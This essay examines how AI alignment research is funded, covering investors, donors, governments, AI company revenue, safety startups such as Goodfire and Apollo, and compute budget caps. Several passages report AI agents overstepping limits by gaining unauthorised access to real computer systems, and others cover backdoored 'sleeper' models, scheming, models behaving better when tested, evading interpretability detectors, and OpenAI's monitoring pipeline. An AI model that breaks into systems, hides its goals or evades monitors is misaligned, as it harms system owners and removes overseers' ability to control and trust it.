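**A venture investor** would want a product. The median seed round would pay for all ten people for only about ten months, so the founders would probably start with five and hire a salesperson early. They might build software that watches a customer's AI agents and warns when one misbehaves. The team would then study only whether the software catches failures in that customer's system. Real usage records would be easier to get because customers would supply them, but the company would have good reason to keep its best methods secret. A finding that no available test predicts real behaviour would be important for the public to know, but it might leave the company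 with nothing to sell.

**A donor** could leave the research question unchanged and ask the team to publish everything, including a negative result. It might commit $10 million over two years, with the last $5 million dependent on progress. That would push the team to produce something convincing by the end of the second year, perhaps by studying fewer models. But the donor couldn't supply records of how people actually use the models, and without them the team could only compare one kind of test with another.

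**A government** would probably fit the study to an existing programme. Under a grant, a university might staff it with more doctoral students and fewer experienced engineers, which would lower the cost but slow the work. Under a contract, the agency might ask for a standard test its own staff could use and set a delivery date for each part. Either way, the models named in the proposal could be out of date before the money arrived. A government institute that already tests unreleased models could offset this delay by giving the team access to those models.

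**An AI company** could easily afford the study. Anthropic spent $15 million about every 11 hours on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The team could examine the model's internal computations, use the company's own records subject to its privacy rules, and try changes to training if the tests proved misleading. It would probably study only that company's models, though, and managers might reassign its members to fix a problem before a release. They would also decide whether to tell outsiders if the company's safety tests didn't work.

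The donor's terms suit this study best, but only if the team can also get a company's records. A grant for the full three years, and a written agreement that lets the team use those records and publish whatever it finds, would keep most of the original design. The team should negotiate that agreement before it hires ten people.

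## Can AI companies pay for alignment research out of revenue?

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion from customers in the first half of 2026, about a hundred times Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. A company that size can afford most alignment projects. People disagree much more about whether a group that cares about safety should sell AI, and about how much of the revenue reaches alignment research.

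### The argument for selling products

The usual argument for a commercial safety company is that some important alignment problems appear only in frontier models, which cost more to build than donors will give. A group that wants to study those problems therefore has to build the models with investors' money and eventually sell something.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Vox in 2023 that a lack of chances to experiment on frontier models was badly holding back safety research. Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist, thinks theorists go wrong without something real to test their ideas on. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, was then planning a version of Claude with a public goal of being helpful and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether ordinary training with human feedback would remove the hidden goal. Kaplan thought it might,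 because deception is inefficient. Hubinger replied that if the goal did disappear, the team might not have tried hard enough to create a deceptive model.

In the version of this work the team published in January 2024, models behaved badly only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular year. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. This only partly supports Kaplan's claim, because the team saw the trend by comparing models of several sizes, most of them small.

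The incidents of summer 2026 are better evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Researchers might find motivated reasoning in a much weaker model, but they couldn't watch a model break into a real system until they had one that was good at hacking.

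OpenAI's early years support the claim about donors. When it opened as a nonprofit in December 2015, its backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. Its plans soon required more than that. For GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, OpenAI wanted to use all 10,000 Nvidia processors in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when doctoral students at top universities considered ten a luxury.

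In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, and OpenAI removed it when that began to look likely. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, whose investors can earn any amount.

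Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI and took investors' money from the start, in 2021. By the summer of 2023 they had raised $1.45 billion, including about $400 million from Google, and a leaked presentation showed they wanted up to $5 billion more over two years. They tried to limit what investors could demand in return. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives it some legal protection if shareholders sue it for failing to maximise profit. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told Vox that it might be the wrong company for people who care only about their financial return. The founders also planned a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic equity and would eventually elect three of the five directors.

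The Indian Express reports that under Anthropic's draft share prospectus, a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on important matters. This protects the company's research from shareholders who would rather spend the money on something else, but the founders could still redirect the money themselves.

### Does selling AI do more harm than the research does good?

Critics mainly worry that a safety company that sells frontier models speeds up the race to build them. Whether the company still helps depends on how much research it adds and how much time it takes away. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole field does 100 units of useful alignment research a year and has ten years before AI becomes too capable to correct. A new company adds 20 units a year. If its products and discoveries shorten the ten years to nine, the field does 1,080 units instead of 1,000,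 and the company has helped. If they shorten them to eight, the total falls to 960.

Kaplan would probably object, fairly, that a year of research on a weak model is less useful than a year on one that is nearly dangerous. But faster progress also gives researchers less time with each new model, including the last few before models become dangerous.

Nobody knows how much Anthropic has shortened the time available for alignment research, if at all. Several of its founders led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, where they argued that a careful group should get ahead so that it had time to make its models safe before release. Critics reply that Google and others held back from spending heavily on language models until OpenAI's ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022, so the progress wasn't inevitable when the founders helped to start it.

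Critics can also cite Anthropic's prospectus. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic tells investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the full filing, thinks the business plan depends mainly on having AI build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

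On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and some people who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all share the same objection.

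Amodei had answered a similar attack in October from Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, in an exchange Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin had listed things that made Anthropic look like any other company in a race, including computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on speeding up its own research, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that Anthropic had delayed the release of Mythos, supported California's AI safety law, backed limits on chip exports, refused to sell to companies based in China, and promised shares to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

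Both lists can be accurate, because Anthropic may be more careful than its rivals and still speed up the race. Amodei's list is mostly evidence that Anthropic is careful.

Another objection is that researchers don't need to own a frontier model to study one. The UK AI Security Institute found the Mythos 5 incident in its own tests, without selling anything. This objection is stronger now than in 2021, because several companies will build frontier models whether or not a safety-minded group joins them. The reply is that outsiders with access to a model can test it, but they still can't retrain it to see whether a problem goes away, so they can't develop new training methods.

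Competition could also eat up the safety budget, a problem OpenAI has already had. The company would then take the risks of selling AI without doing much of the research that was supposed to justify them. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety investments are unclear.

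### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never received anything close to the promised amount.

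OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than 20%. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published one substantial paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but Kahn's sources said the shortage ruled out its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. The sources were anonymous, and one disagreed with the rest about when the trouble began, but they agreed that the team was short of compute.

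The promise was also vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. Even 20% a year would have been a falling share of OpenAI's total compute, because the promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the total had doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, and the team would have received 5.3% of OpenAI's compute over the whole period. At 5% a year, it would have received 1.3%.

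A company could therefore have kept this promise in full while spending about one in every 75 dollars of its compute budget on the research. The promise would be more useful if the company stated what total the share is taken from and when the compute will arrive, and let someone outside the company check.

### Who pays for Anthropic's research

Until recently, investors paid for nearly all the research at Anthropic. The table uses figures that Tom's Hardware took or estimated from the prospectus.

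| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Left after serving customers, partner fees and marketing | About $20 million | About $10.8 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In early 2025, the remaining customer revenue would have covered less than 2% of this compute. A year later, it covered all of the compute and left nearly $5 billion for salaries and other costs. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used over the half-year. It reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the same period, but $72 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by the increased value of its shares.

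Anthropic still has investors' money in reserve. It had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. A safety-minded company can cover its costs from sales, at least in a good year, but Anthropic needed about five years of investors' money first.

Anthropic's strong finances may not last. Tom's Hardware puts the total value of its computing deals at roughly $800 billion, much of it under contracts Anthropic can't cancel. The five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in mid-2026. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contract.

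If Anthropic's sales fell sharply, it would have idle chips that it still had to pay for. Safety researchers could use them at almost no extra cost, but managers would be under great pressure to use them for a new model that might win customers back.

### How much of it goes to safety

Anthropic's share prospectus gives no total for its spending on safety research, as The Indian Express points out. The best evidence of that spending is a set of figures the company published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

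Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. "Safety" here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), so the share for alignment alone must be smaller. However, Soni reports for Reuters that Anthropic classified work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative for that reason.

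News reports disagree about what a separate figure of 12% measures. Soni describes it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carried out, and Infobae, The Indian Express and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* read it in much the same way. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) treats it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work of every kind, which would make it a measure of automation rather than safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that between 6% and 12% of compute went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Soni's reading is the most likely, because most of the reports share it and Ghaffary's range fits it, although "monitoring" is too narrow a word for what Anthropic counted. If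 Soni is right, safety's share of compute was twice as large in the research done by Anthropic's AI agents as in its research overall.

Applying the 6% figure to the minimum of $5.93 billion in the table above gives a rough estimate of $356 million.

This estimate assumes that one week in July was typical of the half-year that had ended two weeks earlier, that safety researchers used chips of average cost, and that all of the $5.93 billion counts as AI research and development. The last assumption is certainly wrong, because the sum includes costs such as Claude use by staff in other departments. If a quarter of it had nothing to do with AI research, the estimate would fall to $267 million. If the whole sum counted but safety's share over the half-year was 3%, safety compute would have cost $178 million. Other errors bias the estimate downward, because the $5.93 billion is a minimum and Anthropic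 left out work that served both purposes equally. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "a few hundred million dollars."

Salaries would add to this cost, and according to Business Today, some safety research depends more on people than on compute. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026. Assuming, as a guess, that 5% of them worked on safety and cost as much as the average employee did in the third quarter, their pay for six months would be about $170 million.

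Even the low estimates are large for the field. The central estimate is about seven times what Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety in all of 2024, though Anthropic's definition of safety may be wider. It is also only about 2% of Anthropic's revenue, so a company with those sales could double its safety compute with little effect on its finances. Sparing the chips would be harder, because customers already want more compute than Anthropic has.

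Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, reports the cost of developing its general AI models together with other shared expenses, so its accounts aren't detailed enough for even a rough estimate like this one.

### Monitoring isn't research

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run the models rather than train them. This 20% is unrelated to the Superalignment promise.

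OpenAI introduced the system after its AI agents broke into its own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine what the model did, its available reasoning and the surrounding events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, and are expected to stop the activity if they can't.

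Monitoring is an operating cost. Researchers had to invent the detectors, and the alerts may give them data to study, but most of the compute goes to running the same checks repeatedly. A company could spend heavily on monitoring without learning anything about how to train a model that doesn't need it. OpenAI lists alignment separately, as work that makes harmful actions less likely in the first place.

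The 20% is also a share of the compute used for monitored inference, which is much smaller than OpenAI's total compute. If monitored inference used 30% of the company's chips, the monitoring would need another 6%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* wrongly describes the overhead as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says the system covers training and tests in which the more capable models use tools, plus all tool use by Astra, the most capable of them.

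Delaying a release for safety also costs money, which research budgets don't include. OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned training run of that type on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. For a company with billions of dollars in sales, a late release can easily cost more than a year of alignment research. OpenAI's willingness to accept delays is some evidence against the claim that competition always overrides safety, although it acted only after a serious incident.

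### Publishing compute budgets, and capping them

Anthropic chose the week, the definitions and the publication date itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to make such figures comparable and hard to fake. Each company would log every job its chips run, including details such as the user, the type of chip and the time taken. It would convert the different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose, using a mixture of AI and human reviewers. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the result.

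Dean and Larsen would also move compute away from capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. They illustrate how one company's budget might change.

| Use of compute | Without a limit | With compute moved |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data used in training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
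| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the first column, research that doesn't advance capabilities takes about 6% of all research compute, the same as Anthropic's figure for safety. In the second, it takes nearly three times as much compute. Spending 11% of its whole compute bill on such research would have cost Anthropic almost $1 billion in the first half of 2026. But most of the freed compute would go to customers, so the company would have more to sell. That makes the plan cheaper than it looks, at least until customers lose interest in models that improve more slowly.

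Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period when AI rapidly improves itself) by one year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research compute. If a company cut research compute from 66% of its chips to 15% and kept the same labour, C would fall to 0.23 of its old level. Since 0.23^0.45 is about 0.51, progress would, as a rough estimate, be half as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI labour needs compute too.

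The formula also affects whether a cap is the right policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic also increased its research compute during this period, and that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the increase. If so, a limit on research compute would act on one of the main causes of the acceleration.

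The limit would have to cover all capabilities research, as OpenAI's experience shows. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when the company restricted work on Astra in August for security reasons, the chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers working on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total in the workloads OpenAI examined hardly changed. A rule against one dangerous project would probably shift chips to other projects in the same way.

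The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, prefers a conditional rule. Policymakers would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company would have an incentive to move resources into safety work, or into getting existing AI to more users, only if it crossed a threshold. This avoids slowing research that turns out to be harmless, but someone has to notice in time that a company has crossed a threshold, and companies are already automating their research quickly.

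All of these rules need a definition of capabilities research, and companies would have a strong reason to relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that still works when companies try to get around it. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss something that speeds up AI. Dean and Larsen are similarly strict and count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic used a looser rule. It counted work that served capabilities and safety equally as capabilities research, which suggests that work leaning towards safety could count as safety research. Anthropic's 6% figure for safety would probably be lower under Dean and Larsen's rule.

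Auditing can't remove this problem. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, and think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed everything the company in their example initially devotes to non-capabilities research. Such an audit could enforce a cap on capabilities research fairly well but couldn't confirm a small safety budget.

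The strict definition would also hinder alignment research. Training a model to be more honest about its work, or to stop cheating on tests, makes it both safer and a better product. Under a 15% cap, alignment researchers who wanted to try a new training method on a frontier model would have to compete for compute with the teams building the next one. Outsiders can't do these experiments, and being able to do them was the main reason for starting a commercial safety company. A cap could exempt them, but companies would then have a strong incentive to describe their most valuable training runs as alignment research.

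## Can safety startups live on investors and customers?

A group can sell safety work without building a frontier model, such as by testing other companies' models, monitoring AI agents at work, or selling tools for examining a model's internal computations. Investors have put at least $540 million into startups that do this work, and almost 40% of it went to Goodfire. Few of the startups disclose their revenue, so it is much easier to show that they can live on investors than on customers.

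### What they sell

AI companies and governments buy testing and red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside tests of GPT-5 that covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking, among other areas. An AI company might want such tests for every major release, but only a handful of companies make frontier models.

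Monitoring has far more possible customers, because any business that uses AI agents might want it. Fortune's *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026) describes a Paris startup with 20 staff whose software checks the inputs and outputs of a company's AI models against the company's own rules. Financial IT's *Manifold Announces $8 Million Seed Funding Round* (2026) describes a similar business that protects employees' computers from the agents running on them. Each round was at least about twice the median seed round for software companies.

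Some startups sell certification and insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raised $15 million in 2025 to audit AI agents against a standard it had written and to insure the businesses that use them. Failures by insured agents lead to claims, so the company has a good commercial reason to learn which tests predict failures in real use.

A few investors specialise in safety startups. Juniper Ventures, for instance, has backed Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. Incubators also give new companies a few months of training and introductions.

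### Goodfire

Goodfire, founded in June 2024, sells interpretability tools. Its first product, Ember, worked on language models that anyone can download. Goodfire recorded a model's internal activity and trained a second network to split it into "features", patterns that match something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm or a request for code. Customers could turn a feature up or down and see how the model's answers changed.

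Ember was unlikely to earn much. According to Contrary Research, part of a venture firm, Goodfire charged $1.90 per million tokens for the larger of Ember's two models in 2025 and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that used its whole allowance all year would have paid about $50,000. Goodfire would have needed twenty such customers to bring in $1 million, unless it gave some of them higher limits.

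Goodfire has since begun selling more expensive products and services. *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, puts the price of Silico, an AI agent that carries out machine learning research, at $1,000 per user per month. Projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost more than $1 million. A $1 million project brings in about as much as 83 Silico users do in a year.

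Goodfire has probably raised far more from investors than it has earned from customers. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced its first round. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* followed in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million in February 2026, bringing the total to $207 million in 18 months. The last round valued the company at $1.25 billion, up from $200 million ten months earlier. If investors value Goodfire at 20 times its annual revenue, it will need $62.5 million a year, or about 5,200 Silico users, to be worth $1.25 billion.

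Many of Goodfire's customers and partners have goals other than alignment. The company works with the Arc Institute and the Mayo Clinic on models trained on biological data, and it found a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining one such model. Of seven papers that Goodfire lists between 11 February and 4 May 2026, two are about genetics and materials. Four are about how language models behave or how to monitor them, including one on whether models look safer in tests because they recognise that they are being tested. The seventh presents a general technical method. Goodfire still does a good deal of open research that bears on alignment, though a donor who gave $207 million for alignment would probably expect less of the work to be on subjects like genetics.

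Some safety researchers object more to how Goodfire now uses interpretability. Goodfire's *Intentional design* proposes guiding training with what the company finds inside a model, and Goodfire has already used this approach to halve a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The researchers worry that if training penalises a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought, the model may learn to have the same thought in a form the detector misses. The detector would then no longer be useful to researchers either. Goodfire's method differs somewhat, because it splits the training signal into meaningful parts and chooses which to apply. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* leaves open whether that difference is enough to avoid the problem. Goodfire has a commercial reason to think it is, since customers will pay for fewer hallucinations.

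In summer 2026, OpenAI staff were trying to understand why their agents had broken into computer systems, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times. No sale followed. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of the same report. A sale at $5 billion would have given the investors of April 2025 roughly 22 times their money in little more than a year, after allowing for the shares Goodfire sold in 2026, which is almost three times what early-stage investors typically want.

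In November, Goodfire agreed to put researchers inside OpenAI to examine models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research began in 2023 as a nonprofit, with a start-up grant from Open Philanthropy. It soon took on some paid work, developing tests for deception for the UK AI Security Institute and advising an AI company on part of a safety policy. But raising money took more time and effort than Apollo had expected. Its *18 Month Update* (2024) reports that its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising and that it was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year.

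Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. It said it did this mainly because demand for its tests was growing faster than a nonprofit could serve, and because it expected frontier AI safety to become a large market (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised a seed round of undisclosed size, led by the venture firm 50Y.

A charity can't give its assets to a company with private shareholders. Apollo therefore paid an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property, and the new company bought it at that price. The nonprofit will spend its remaining money on its original purpose, perhaps by supporting other people who work on evaluations. Apollo also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI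 researcher. If the board grows to six, it will add a second mission director. Mission directors will hold only a third of the votes, so they can't block a commercial decision on their own in an ordinary majority vote.

Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced the company's product, Watcher, in February. Watcher monitors AI coding agents and can block an action or steer an agent back to its task. By November, Apollo was advertising that Watcher monitored trillions of tokens a month for growing technology firms and multinationals.

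About 630 of the $125-a-day agents described earlier would use two trillion tokens a month, since each would use about 3.2 billion, mostly by rereading stored text. If Apollo doesn't count rereading, reaching the same total would take about 11,000 agents. A few large engineering departments could account for 630 agents, while 11,000 would be a substantial business. Either way, Watcher has real users within a year of its launch, and *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* describes a shortage of people as the main obstacle to Apollo's monitoring work.

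Apollo Research is still doing research. Its *AI Agent Monitoring* lists five research publications and two product announcements between January and October 2026. In one study, Apollo had 16 language models rate the severity of coding agents' behaviour to see which would make good monitors. It also attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to approve their coding agents' actions, and is working with OpenAI to fix the weaknesses it found.

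Apollo Research's work on scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while appearing aligned, has moved away from what customers are most likely to buy. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the team's first priority is to find out whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. Tests of current models come second, because they can't show what the next generation will do. Customers don't pay for all of this work. When Apollo converted, it said that donors would continue to fund part of its governance work and some of its research.

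### Irregular and Conjecture

OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) name three independent groups that test its models: Apollo, the nonprofit METR, and Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular. In September 2025, Irregular announced $80 million in funding from investors. It measures how well frontier models can hack and works on defences against attacks, so AI companies have a pressing reason to hire it. Most of this work is safety research rather than alignment research.

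Conjecture opened in London in 2022 with money from technology investors and planned to pay for alignment research by selling products. In 2023 it released Verbalize, a speech-to-text tool. Customers had plenty of alternatives, including a speech model that OpenAI gave away. Selling transcription also taught Conjecture little about alignment, whereas Apollo's researchers can learn from every failure Watcher catches. Lee Sharkey, who worked on interpretability at Conjecture, left to co-found Apollo and later joined Goodfire, so some of the expertise outlasted Conjecture's plan.

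### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The founders said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and it would sell nothing before then. The company raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. The combined $3 billion is almost 19 times Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

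This arrangement removes the pressure to please customers, but the investors still expect a profit. Someone who invested at a $32 billion valuation and wants five times their money needs the company to be worth at least $160 billion. It is also unclear how much of the $3 billion pays for alignment research, since the company has to build the superintelligence too.

A company with no product is worth little if its staff leave. *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) reports that Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for a large payday at Meta, and that some venture firms back both a startup and the larger company that is hiring away its people.

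### How much have investors put in?

One dataset, which runs to June 2026, lists $268.5 million of equity investment in safety startups: $108.5 million for Protect AI, $50 million each for HiddenLayer and Goodfire, $40 million for Gray Swan and $20 million for Lakera. All of these except Goodfire mainly sell services that protect AI systems from attackers or test them for flaws, and those four companies received more than 80% of the total. The dataset leaves out Goodfire's first and third rounds.

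Adding those rounds and the other companies above gives very different totals.

| Companies counted | Equity raised |
|---|---|
| Goodfire | $207 million |
| Goodfire, Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera | $426 million |
| Those five, plus Irregular, White Circle, Manifold and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | $540 million |
| All nine, plus Safe Superintelligence | $3.5 billion |

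The third row is probably the most useful total for safety startups in the broad sense, though it is a minimum because it excludes Apollo's undisclosed round and many smaller companies. Including every firm that sells software to test or secure AI would make the total much higher, but it would then be an even worse guide to funding for alignment research. The first row is a better guide to that, though some of that money also pays for salespeople and work on genetics.

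### Is a company better than a charity?

In 2023, before co-founding Goodfire, Eric Ho argued that for-profit safety organisations could grow much faster than nonprofits by raising money from different sources. Ho also expected companies that worked on short-term safety problems to become well placed to work on long-term ones.

Ho was right about the money at the time. Apollo was still asking donors for seven-figure commitments four months before Goodfire raised $50 million. But donors have become much richer since then. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits generous donors with helping it hire excellent researchers and experienced managers, and METR has remained a nonprofit. A group doing work like Apollo's can now grow without investors, at least if the big donors like it.

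Speed is a weaker reason to become a company than it first appears, because many donors decide at least as quickly as venture investors do. Luthien, which builds safeguards for coding agents, converted from a nonprofit in 2026 partly because grant cycles were slower than the market it wanted to influence. It was also still waiting for the US tax authorities to make donations to it tax-deductible, and its incubator, Seldon Lab, accepts only for-profits. Companies probably save the most time later, once they have paying customers and can hire without applying for funding.

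Equity helps startups compete on pay. A researcher given 0.1% of Goodfire at its April 2025 valuation would have held a stake worth $200,000, and about $1.1 million on paper ten months later. A nonprofit can't offer anything comparable. However, the gain isn't guaranteed, and the researcher also has a personal financial interest in whatever makes the company more valuable.

Ho's argument about long-term risks is harder to judge. Watcher gives Apollo's researchers a stream of real failures to study, and Apollo thinks much of what it learns will carry over to more capable systems. But as Irving warns, today's agents may not have the problems that matter most in later ones. If they don't, having more customers won't reveal those problems.

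Critics mainly fear that a startup will shift its research towards whatever sells. The evidence so far is mixed. Goodfire has moved into biology and into improving models, while Apollo's research has focused more on future systems since it took investors' money. But Apollo converted less than a year ago, and commercial pressure usually grows when a company has to raise its next round.

Having few customers may be a bigger problem. The AI companies have the most use for alignment tools, but they can build their own. Contrary Research lists this among Goodfire's main risks, and Anthropic, one of Goodfire's investors, has its own interpretability team. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI took on Goodfire, Apollo, METR and Transluce under political pressure, after its agents had gone rogue. Demand that depends on accidents and political pressure could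 fall quickly if both subside.

Startups that do well may not stay independent. Large security companies bought Protect AI and Lakera in 2025, so nearly half the equity in the $268.5 million dataset went to firms that have since been sold. A sale hardly matters for a product that blocks attacks on chatbots, because the buyer will want to keep selling it, but it could matter a lot for Goodfire. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, other AI developers might have lost access to its tools, and OpenAI could have decided which findings to publish. Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer for commercial reasons, so a higher one might succeed.

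Secrecy hasn't become a serious problem at either Goodfire or Apollo, judging by how much they publish. The risk is greater for work done inside AI companies, where the client can restrict publication.

### Which work has found a customer?

Businesses pay for monitoring and security because their AI agents can already delete data or leak secrets. AI companies and governments pay for tests of dangerous abilities and deception, but there are few such buyers. Interpretability also has customers, though many of them want better models or new scientific results. Alignment research benefits from their spending mainly because it can use the same tools.

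There is little sign that customers will pay for public goods such as theory or published research on whether more capable models will develop goals of their own. Investors may fund this work for a few years in the hope that it leads to a product. Otherwise it still depends on donors and governments, or on AI companies that choose to do it themselves.

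## How much do donors give now, and how do they decide?

Donors committed roughly $500 million to AI safety in 2025, about 70% of it from Coefficient Giving. Much of the research that customers and investors won't pay for therefore depends on one organisation's decisions.

### The current figures

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, and it had committed $352 million in August alone. Its giving grew faster than it had planned. In March it had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to start new organisations instead.

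Technical safety research gets less than half of this money. It received $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. If the average grant lasts two years, $1 billion of commitments would pay for about $500 million of work a year.

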